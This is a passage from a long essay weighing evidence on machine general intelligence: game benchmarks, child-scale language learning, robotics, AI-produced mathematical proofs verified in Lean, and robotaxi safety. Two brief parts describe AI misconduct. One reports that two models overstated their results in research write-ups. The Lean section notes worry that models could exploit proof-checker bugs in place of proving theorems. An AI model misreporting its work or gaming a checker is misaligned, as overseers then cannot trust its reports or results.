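Some people think such tests became unnecessary long ago. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in computer science, linguistics and philosophy argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth across many kinds of thinking. In their view, it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, or a humanlike way of working, since an intelligent alien might not have one. Leading models converse, write, program and solve difficult mathematical problems. We consider people intelligent when they do these things, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and colleagues see no good reason to treat machines differently.

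The comparison with people is only partly persuasive. Judging people by a sample of their behavior works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a theorem can almost certainly learn a simple game. This inference has failed badly for machines. A month after the comment appeared, the best models, which could handle a broad range of familiar subjects, scored under 1% on unfamiliar games that many members of the public solved within 20 minutes.

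Chen and colleagues could reasonably reply that the models may have had the intelligence but been held back by the test harness. Models from that spring and summer did far better when they could remember their reasoning or write programs. This explanation works for some games, but not for those where the extra help made no difference. A harness that tells a model to form hypotheses and test them also supplies part of the ability being tested.

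Another objection concerns how much data models need to learn. Chen and colleagues hold that a system can be intelligent even if it needed far more data than a person to become so, whereas Chollet would count that against it. They disagree partly about what the word "intelligence" means, but biological-level intelligence requires both ability and efficient learning, so a system would have to demonstrate both.

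Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks approximate patterns in their training data and become unreliable outside them. On this view, good performance on many kinds of tasks shows only that the training data was varied. The ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 are harder to explain this way than conversation or exam answers, because the models had to work out the rules of each game by playing it. Marcus could still say that the games resemble ones in the training data. Critics can always make this objection unless testers specify in advance what counts as new.

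### Behavior, representations and mechanisms

Test scores are behavioral evidence, which shows what a system does. Representational evidence shows that a network's internal activity contains certain information. Mechanistic evidence shows how the network uses that information to produce its behavior.

An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates all of these. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. This behavior could have come from memorized sequences. The researchers then trained a small program to read the network's internal activity, and the program could work out which squares held black or white discs, although the network had never been shown a board. Finally, they altered the internal activity to match a different position. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position,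 so it was using its record of the board to predict moves.

A network can also perform well with a poor internal model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on New York taxi rides, and it gave valid directions nearly every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its output was full of impossible roads. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, its accuracy fell to about two thirds. A test using only ordinary trips would have missed this weakness.

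Almost all the public evidence about Astra is behavioral. ARC Prize was impressed by the notes Astra kept during the games, a compact shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Such notes suggest that the model was tracking the game, but what a model writes may differ from the processing that chooses its moves. In the adapter, ARC Prize cannot see the hidden reasoning.

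A separate trial showed more of how Astra played. ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and in a maze game with guards it wrote a program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Anyone can read those programs to see how they select moves. They explain how the model and its tools played the game, but not how the network wrote the programs. Human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't comparable with theirs.

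*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that a machine may solve a task in the same number of actions as a person but represent the task differently. This difference need not make the machine less capable, so evidence about its internal workings is mainly useful for predicting how it will perform on untested problems. If researchers found the part of Astra's internal activity that represents a game's rules, changed it, and saw Astra's moves change to match, they would have better reason to expect Astra to handle a new set of rules.

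### Stronger tests

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* also points out that existing tests don't measure whether a system changes its reasoning when the evidence changes. A tester could let a player master a game and then swap two of the controls without warning. People would presumably be confused for a few moves and then adjust. If a machine that had been beating them kept pressing the old keys, its earlier score would have overstated how well it copes with change. Adjusting as quickly as people did would be direct evidence of a part of biological-level intelligence that ordinary scores barely measure.

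Other, simpler improvements would settle many disputes. Outsiders could write new games after a model's release, use them once and then publish them, which would rule out leaks. Testers and developers could agree on the harness beforehand, and human players could have notepads if the machine has one. Researchers could give the same test to a model that has trained on games and one that never has, and the difference would show how much of the score comes from practice. Games with chance events or no set goal would address some of the limits that ARC Prize acknowledges.

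Even an excellent set of games covers only a small part of what people do. Older proposals are broader. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested testing whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing machines on the jobs that people are paid to do. The ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage drew up have a similar aim. Broad tests like these cover more of what most people mean by intelligence, but their results are harder to interpret than those of narrow tests. A robot that fails to make coffee may have poor hands rather than poor judgment, and because kitchens and jobs vary, it is hard to tell what caused a success or a failure.

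## How children, animals and machines learn from limited experience

GPT-6 Astra needed few moves to master the ARC-AGI-3 games, but only OpenAI knows how much the model had practiced on similar ones. Many skeptics accept results like this but object to the amount of experience behind them. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2020, supports this objection with a thought experiment. If the internet were unimaginably larger, a program that merely counted which words follow which short strings of words could plausibly win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the essay, this program would still be less intelligent than GPT-4 because it couldn't go beyond the text it had counted.

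On this view, intelligence is the rate at which skill rises with data. A slow learner can still become very skilled where data is plentiful, so slow learning is a minor problem for an AI that writes software. It is a bigger problem for skills with few recorded examples, such as repairing a machine released last week.

### A child's words and a model's

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and 30 to 40 million is roughly the most that a child hears by the age of three, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the total by age 13 at under 100 million. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, compare 10⁷ to 10⁸ words in early childhood with the 10¹² to 10¹³ that modern language models often train on. The smallest and largest ratios are

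$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{8}}=10{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10^{13}}{10^{7}}=1{,}000{,}000$$

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) compares the training data of a small Llama model from Meta with the language a child hears. The model trained on about nine trillion word-pieces. A child who hears 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear that many.

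A model that writes legal briefs is more fairly compared with an adult. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that people encounter 350 million words by college age, which lowers the ratio for the same Llama model to about 26,000. The model's training text also covers far more subjects than any student studies, and nobody knows how much of it the model needed in order to hold a conversation. People, for their part, hear words alongside sights, gestures and replies, while the model gets only text. The ratio therefore shows how much text models are given, but to find out how much they need, researchers have to train one on about as many words as a child hears.

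### Training on a child's portion

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). At first entrants could reread the text as often as they liked, but since 2025 the rules have limited them to the equivalent of ten passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

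The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the pooled judgments of 20 people reach 96%.

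Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists have argued about for decades. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to learn such rules from speech alone, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, and that more data barely helped. Children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

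The models' knowledge of the world is weaker still. Some of the 2025 entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, but Charpentier and colleagues show that they scored only slightly above chance on a test of everyday facts. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten leading models on the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. They scored between 36 and 41 on physical common sense, where guessing gets 37.5. The top model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that read the literature, designed the experiments and analyzed them by itself. Current methods are therefore already being used to try to improve their own data efficiency, although the system's second model scored only 0.23 points higher than its first.

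Wilcox (2025), one of the organizers, argues that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, even if not yet by humanlike means. Bazin and colleagues reply that the results neither refute Chomsky nor prove him right. Both positions fit the scores. Models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn most basic grammar, which slightly favors the current-methods claim. Most entrants are small teams with modest computers, which makes the failures weaker evidence against it.

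The gap in language learning would close if a model trained on a single pass through 100 million words matched a thirteen-year-old at forming questions, following a story and predicting what happens to a dropped glass. If well-funded teams tried a wide range of methods and their models still scored near chance on such tests, the gap would be real and probably fundamental.

### Why children speed up

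A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank measured this acceleration with a model in which the odds that a child says a given word are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=H\,e^{\,\xi-\delta}\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here t is the child's age, a₀ is a fixed reference age, H is a constant for waking hours, ξ is how efficiently the child learns and δ is how hard the word is. The exponent κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, each hour of listening adds as much as the last, and the odds rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months of age. Frank fitted the equation to records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and got values of κ from 10.6 to 13.3. If κ is 11, the odds nearly triple over the same two months.

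Frank then trained language models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed near 1. Children may speed up because the words they know help them work out new ones, a way of learning that these models would lack. But children's memories and brains are also maturing, and the data are parents' reports of the words their children said, so part of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth. If a model's κ rose far above 1 on the same transcripts, that would show that learning alone can produce the acceleration.

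### Learning through a child's eyes

LeCun's comparison of a four-year-old with a language model relied on what children learn from sight. Researchers can test this kind of learning in machines with video from cameras worn on children's heads. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of this video, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to use the first frame for what things look like and the few patches of the second for how they move.

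Aw and colleagues can then find an object's edges without further training by shifting one small patch of it, such as part of a cup, and seeing which other pixels the network moves with it. The network was more than 90% accurate at identifying which of two points was farther away, and it rivaled systems trained on labeled examples at following motion. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Aw and colleagues compared the network with other machines rather than with children, and they did not test whether it treats hidden objects as still existing. The results are still good evidence that current methods can learn a lot about seeing from as much experience as a child gets.

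Models have done badly at learning to connect sights to words from children's video. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of this video with the accompanying speech. On questions with two possible answers, one scored 53.6% and the other 50.5%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar number of captioned photographs, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled all the captions. Captions describe their photographs, but parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at. Adding the video didn't improve the models' language either. What a child sees may well contain enough information, as LeCun supposes, but these models couldn't use it to learn what words mean.

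Lin and colleagues will consider their challenge a success if models trained only on the children's video close a meaningful part of the gap with models trained on web-scale data, which score roughly 80% to 93%, without getting worse at vision or language. Such models would also have to work beyond the children's video, and *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on video from three babies generalized very poorly to video filmed by adults.

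### Whether evolution did the training

A common reply to all these comparisons is that evolution had already shaped babies' brains, so perhaps a model's training on trillions of words corresponds to evolution and childhood combined.

The size of the genome limits how much of a head start it can provide. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) estimates that a full description of the brain's connections would take 4.6 petabytes, about six million times as much. Genes therefore can't list the connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that they instead hold general rules for wiring a brain, and that evolution acts like a compression program, keeping the regularities of ancestral life and discarding the details.

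Compressed rules can still encode finished skills. A foal walks within about an hour of birth. Zador, Richards and colleagues argue in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can acquire them quickly, so their learning shouldn't be compared to training a blank network. But a human baby takes about a year to walk. The OpenAI essayist thinks that our species traded ready-made skills for a greater ability to learn, and that language is too recent for evolution to have built in much of it. The essayist estimates that the relevant genetic changes fit into 8 megabytes, which is about 1/22,000 the size of GPT-3.

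Researchers have tried something similar on a smaller scale by compressing a trained network through a "genomic bottleneck" and using the result as the starting point for a new one. According to the essay, compression by a factor of up to 361 gave the new network a much better start but did not improve its final performance. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A small network generated the weights of a larger one and found equally good solutions in far more compressed form.

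Some newborn abilities may require less built-in knowledge than people assume. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared image networks with chicks that had seen only one object since hatching. The chicks could recognize the object from new angles, and so could networks that started from random weights and trained on simulated views from inside the chicks' enclosure.

So evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained language model in our genes. It could easily have stored a better way to learn, because 8 megabytes is plenty of room for a learning procedure, and the code that trains a language model can be much smaller. This supports the network claim, since researchers might find a compact procedure, but it counts somewhat against the current-methods claim, since that procedure may be quite unlike today's. Someone could confirm the head-start reply by compressing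 a network to the size of a genome, letting it grow and train on a child's data, and finding that it ends up with a child's abilities. If the head start kept disappearing by the end of training, a better learning procedure would be the more likely explanation for those abilities.

### Whether learning from a prompt counts

Language models can also learn from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way. If in-context learning is the proper counterpart of human learning, machines may already learn some new tasks as quickly as people do.

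The OpenAI essayist, arguing from evidence available in 2024, rejects this. The essayist describes in-context learning as quick pattern-matching that depends on the training data, and argues that a model trained only on ten-word documents wouldn't be able to handle ones of 10,000 words. In-context learning also takes a lot of data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the internal machinery for it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion word-pieces, at least seven times what a college student has heard, and they saw no robust in-context learning in models trained on BabyLM's data.

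An unfamiliar language is a good test of learning from limited experience. Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and other materials in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This is learning by any ordinary standard, since the model could do something afterward that it couldn't do before. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models got nearly all the benefit from the book's translated examples and hardly any from its explanations of grammar, which were written to teach the language.

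Whether a model's earlier training should count as part of its experience depends on the question. A company that wants an AI to learn its procedures quickly has no reason to care how much data the AI was trained on beforehand. But the training must count when testing the claim that machines learn from as little as people do, just as the teenager's sixteen years counted in LeCun's driving example. If an AI learned a newly invented language as well as students did from the same lessons, and still matched them a month later, that would be strong evidence that prompts and notes are enough for the company's purpose. If models continued to learn from examples but not from explanations, they would still lack one of the main ways people learn quickly.

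### Learning without forgetting

People add skills for decades without losing most of the old ones. This is hard for neural networks because they use the same weights for many skills, and training that adjusts those weights for a new task can ruin them for an old one. One of the designs that Lin and colleagues tested lost 10% to 14% of its language score when they trained it to describe captioned photographs. They continued training the other on language during the new training, and it lost about 2% at most.

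Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, made the problem harder by showing a network one child's recordings, spread over two years, in the order they were made. They then tested whether it could pick which of four pictures matched a word, where guessing would score 25%. An ordinary network that saw everything once scored 27.5%. Their system, which divides the recordings into events and mixes replays of old ones with the new, scored 43.4%. A network that saw the same material 400 times in shuffled order scored 57.3%.

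Replay therefore recovers about half of what the system loses by learning in order. But its visual memory could hold 60% of the recordings. When Jiang and colleagues cut that to 12%, the system's best score fell from 45% to 38.5%, one percentage point above a simpler method that also used replay.

Commercial language models mostly avoid the problem by keeping notes instead of changing their weights. Notes preserve a customer's preferences perfectly but may be worse for skills that people can't put into words, such as recognizing that a client is about to quit. To find out, an employer could give an AI and a new human hire the same job for six months, teach both a new procedure every week, and retest both on the early procedures at the end. If the AI kept up with the human on old and new procedures, it would have closed this gap, with or without changes to its weights. The gap would remain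 if the AI's work stopped improving after the first weeks, or if its accumulating notes began to cause mistakes.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Data is scarcest for physical skills, because nobody has recorded hand movements on the scale of the internet. Engineers usually teach a robot by steering it through a task many times and training a network to imitate the movements. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues used about ten minutes of demonstrations per task to teach a two-armed robot six fiddly tasks, including slotting a battery into place, with success rates mostly between 80% and 90%. By 2025 Google DeepMind was offering a general robot model that could adapt to a new task after 50 to 100 demonstrations.

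A robot that has learned a task on one table may fail on another, so a harder test is whether it can do the task in an unfamiliar home. In 2024 Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues collected about 1,000 demonstrations of each of five simple tasks, such as opening a drawer, in about 40 different places. Their robots then succeeded an average of 90% of the time in new places, with a language model checking the result and telling the robot to retry after a failure. The company Physical Intelligence went further in April 2025. Robots running its π0.5 model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they still made mistakes. The training data included about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. With that many homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained there.

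Robotics has advanced since then, so these results are a minimum for what robots can do now. They show that variety in training helps robots cope with unfamiliar places, as it helps language models with unfamiliar text. But the robots were still far behind most adults, who need to see a new chore only once. A robot that could watch a new chore once or twice in a stranger's house, and then do it as reliably as a human guest, would match people in this kind of learning. If robots trained in many thousands of homes still needed dozens of demonstrations for each new chore, variety alone would not be enough to match people.

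### Tests borrowed from animal research

Zador and colleagues think researchers should try to match animal intelligence before human intelligence. They propose an "embodied Turing test" for each species, in which an artificial beaver has to build a dam and an artificial squirrel has to jump through trees. They argue that abstract thought rests on much older skills of perceiving and moving, so the step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller for a machine that could perceive and move as well as animals such as mice and monkeys. The paper's 27 authors include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, so this criticism comes from within the field. But in the four years since, AI systems have proved open conjectures without first matching a mouse's ability to perceive and move, so machines evidently don't have to acquire these abilities in the order evolution produced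 them.

The Animal-AI environment turns experiments from animal research into a video game. The player moves around a simulated arena looking for food, as a rat or crow might in a laboratory. In some tasks, the food is behind a transparent barrier, and the player has to move away from the food before reaching it. In others, the food rolls out of sight, and the player has to remember that it still exists. In a study published in 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared children aged six to ten with programs from an earlier Animal-AI competition, most of which were trained by reinforcement learning. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at detours and at finding hidden food.

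In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models in the arena, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models completed some of the tasks with no special training, but children did better. Those models are several generations old. GPT-4o also did badly on the first ARC puzzles, which later models mastered, so its failures in the arena are weak evidence of how a model like Astra would do there.

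A current model would provide convincing evidence if it matched the children on detours and hidden food as well as on navigation, playing new arenas through the same camera view with no practice in the environment. If it solved these problems when someone described them in words but failed when it had to see and move, the remaining gap would be in perception and control. If it failed both ways, that would suggest it lacks the basic understanding of objects that Zador and colleagues attribute to almost any animal.

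## What AI systems have done outside tests

The people who write a test know the answers, so critics can always suspect that a model was trained on very similar ones. An unsolved problem in mathematics is less open to this suspicion. If nobody has found a proof, the training data can't contain one, so a model that produces a correct proof can't have memorized it.

Solving an open problem counts as evidence only if nobody had already solved it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the solutions were already in the literature and that Weil took the announcement down. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and a list can show one as open long after someone has answered it in a little-read journal. That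 is very unlikely to happen with a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

### From unit distances to the Unique Games Conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with many more pairs. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. According to OpenAI, the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

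On 28 August OpenAI began training another internal model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October the company released 722 of its manuscripts, in 372 sets of related results (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can subscribe to, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

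The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the day its name in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result that most affected his household was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward for as long as he had known her. The conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, concerns puzzles with many variables, each taking one of k values. Every constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, finding it is easy, because a solver can guess one value and follow the constraints from there.

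The puzzles become much harder when a few constraints have to fail. Let m be the largest share of the constraints that any assignment satisfies. The conjecture states that for every ε and δ above zero, however small, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with

$$m\ge 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{from puzzles with}\qquad m\le\delta$$

Unless P = NP, no fast method could reliably tell a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable. It follows that even slightly beating the standard approximations is also NP-hard for many practical optimization problems.

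The proof has a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. No human had understood the proof when Aaronson wrote about it. Moshkovitz told him that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using, and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

### The Riemann hypothesis and how people checked it

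Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) the standard smooth estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward,

$$\left|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)\right|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The formula allows an error of up to about 1.1 million there, and similar limits hold however far anyone counts.

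On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. There is no ordinary paper. Written versions ran to over 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

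Nobody can referee that proof by reading it, but a reader needs to trust only the statement of the theorem and the program that checks the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers tested both within a day. The formal statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it before Alpöge used it. Dozens of people compiled his code, and two tools confirmed that its final theorem was the one in Mathlib. Several independent programs then checked the proof.

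The last step mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he had built a checker that was formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

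The human contribution was much larger than in October. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with a model and doesn't show what Claude would have done alone, though no expert had proved the hypothesis without such a model in 167 years.

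### Late November and December

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, a fairly small number of additions and multiplications gives the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent needs more than any fixed power of the matrix's size n. Both companies proved this, but with different bounds, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares. Up to constants in the exponents, they are

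$$e^{(\log n)^{4/3}}\ \text{(Anthropic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{(\log n)^{5/4}}\ \text{(OpenAI)}$$

Two companies getting there with different bounds makes it less likely that the ability is a peculiarity of one model.

The next day OpenAI released its model's proof that no method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in fewer than about n^(9/4) steps. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since 1969. The model had brought it down to 9/4 in October. If n is 10,000, that means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the lowest possible exponent was 2.

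In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a counterexample. The conjecture is that any space that is topologically a four-sphere is also smoothly one. The four-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from a fixed point in five-dimensional space. Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them up, and smoothly the same if there is such a map that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which matches the number line with itself continuously, but whose inverse isn't smooth because it has a vertical tangent at zero.

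To show that no smooth map exists, mathematicians need an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. The lead paper uses one based on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined a few years earlier. The Lean proof uses a different invariant and establishes that one counterexample exists, but it doesn't cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the lasagna route has no Lean proof yet and invites people to use their AIs to formalize it.

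### New proofs and old patterns

These results are hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training, even if the prediction concerns new patterns rather than new strings of words. The proofs vary in how much they rely on existing work. The lasagna argument follows a research program that people had laid out. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, finds most of the number theory of the last 50 years in the Riemann proof. The unit-distance proof applied tools from one field to another, and Moshkovitz saw something new in the code behind the Unique Games proof. On matrix multiplication, a system that only repeated the opinions in its training data would have favored the wrong answer.

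The models recombine what mathematicians wrote, as mathematicians themselves do. If recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the criticism that models only recombine no longer identifies much of a limit on what they can do.

Critics also cannot easily claim that they expected this. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. He complains that skeptics now dismiss each success and call the next thing the real test. Anyone who thought success nearly impossible under current methods should change their mind a great deal, and several forecasters have. But these results measure performance. When a model has read most of the world's published mathematics and can practice endlessly against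 a program that marks its work, we learn little from its success about how much a learner could do with a graduate student's reading.

### The attempts behind a success

Companies announce successes. In August, when OpenAI published solutions to ten hard problems, Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave no figure for the problems it had paid to attempt without solving. This matters for estimating reliability. If a system has a chance p of solving any one problem and its owner tries n of them, the chance of at least one success to announce is

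$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system has an independent 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one. A system that nearly always fails can therefore still regularly produce successes to report.

OpenAI counted about 4,000 attempted problems for the October release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% of the results (about 156) had complete Lean certificates. By OpenAI's description, then, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

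Most mathematicians never solve a major open problem, so a 94% failure rate on such problems is not a weakness by human standards. The failures also don't weaken the proofs that pass checking. Unlike a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, 17 million lines of valid argument can't be the result of luck. Hidden failures affect only estimates of how often a machine can do such work.

Uncontrolled conditions are a bigger problem for judging what the machine did by itself. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the October results. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI directed its Navier–Stokes effort at an often-ignored part of the problem after learning of his work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies his allegations. Outsiders can't determine how much such direction contributes because they can't run the model. AGMAI's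 *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on its releases, asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

Some reports give better evidence. In February, a group of mathematicians issued First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten, so readers could count the failures. After the unit-distance proof, OpenAI also measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computation, which is more informative than a single success.

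### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. OpenAI's models have settled famous conjectures, but they still fail at many of the tasks the company's researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

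These figures include failures, which makes them more useful than a list of successes, but the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose only tasks that looked feasible, 46% overstates the agents' ability. If they chose harder tasks in October than in March, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

Epoch AI ran a more controlled trial, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

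This is direct evidence of a shortfall in the models tested. But the comparison is harsher than it looks, because reporting bias affects human research too. Epoch chose a method that had worked, which leaves out the researchers who spent the same months on ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same assignment might also have fallen far short. Giving the task to a dozen human teams, with the same budget and no knowledge of the method, would show what score counts as human-level.

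### Cars on real roads

Driverless cars that carry the public have to handle roads that haven't been simplified for them, and their operators can't choose which trips to count. Waymo, which gives more than half a million rides a week, analyzed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Luck is a poor explanation for that difference over so many miles. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on choosing the right human drivers for comparison, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error in that choice wouldn't eliminate it.

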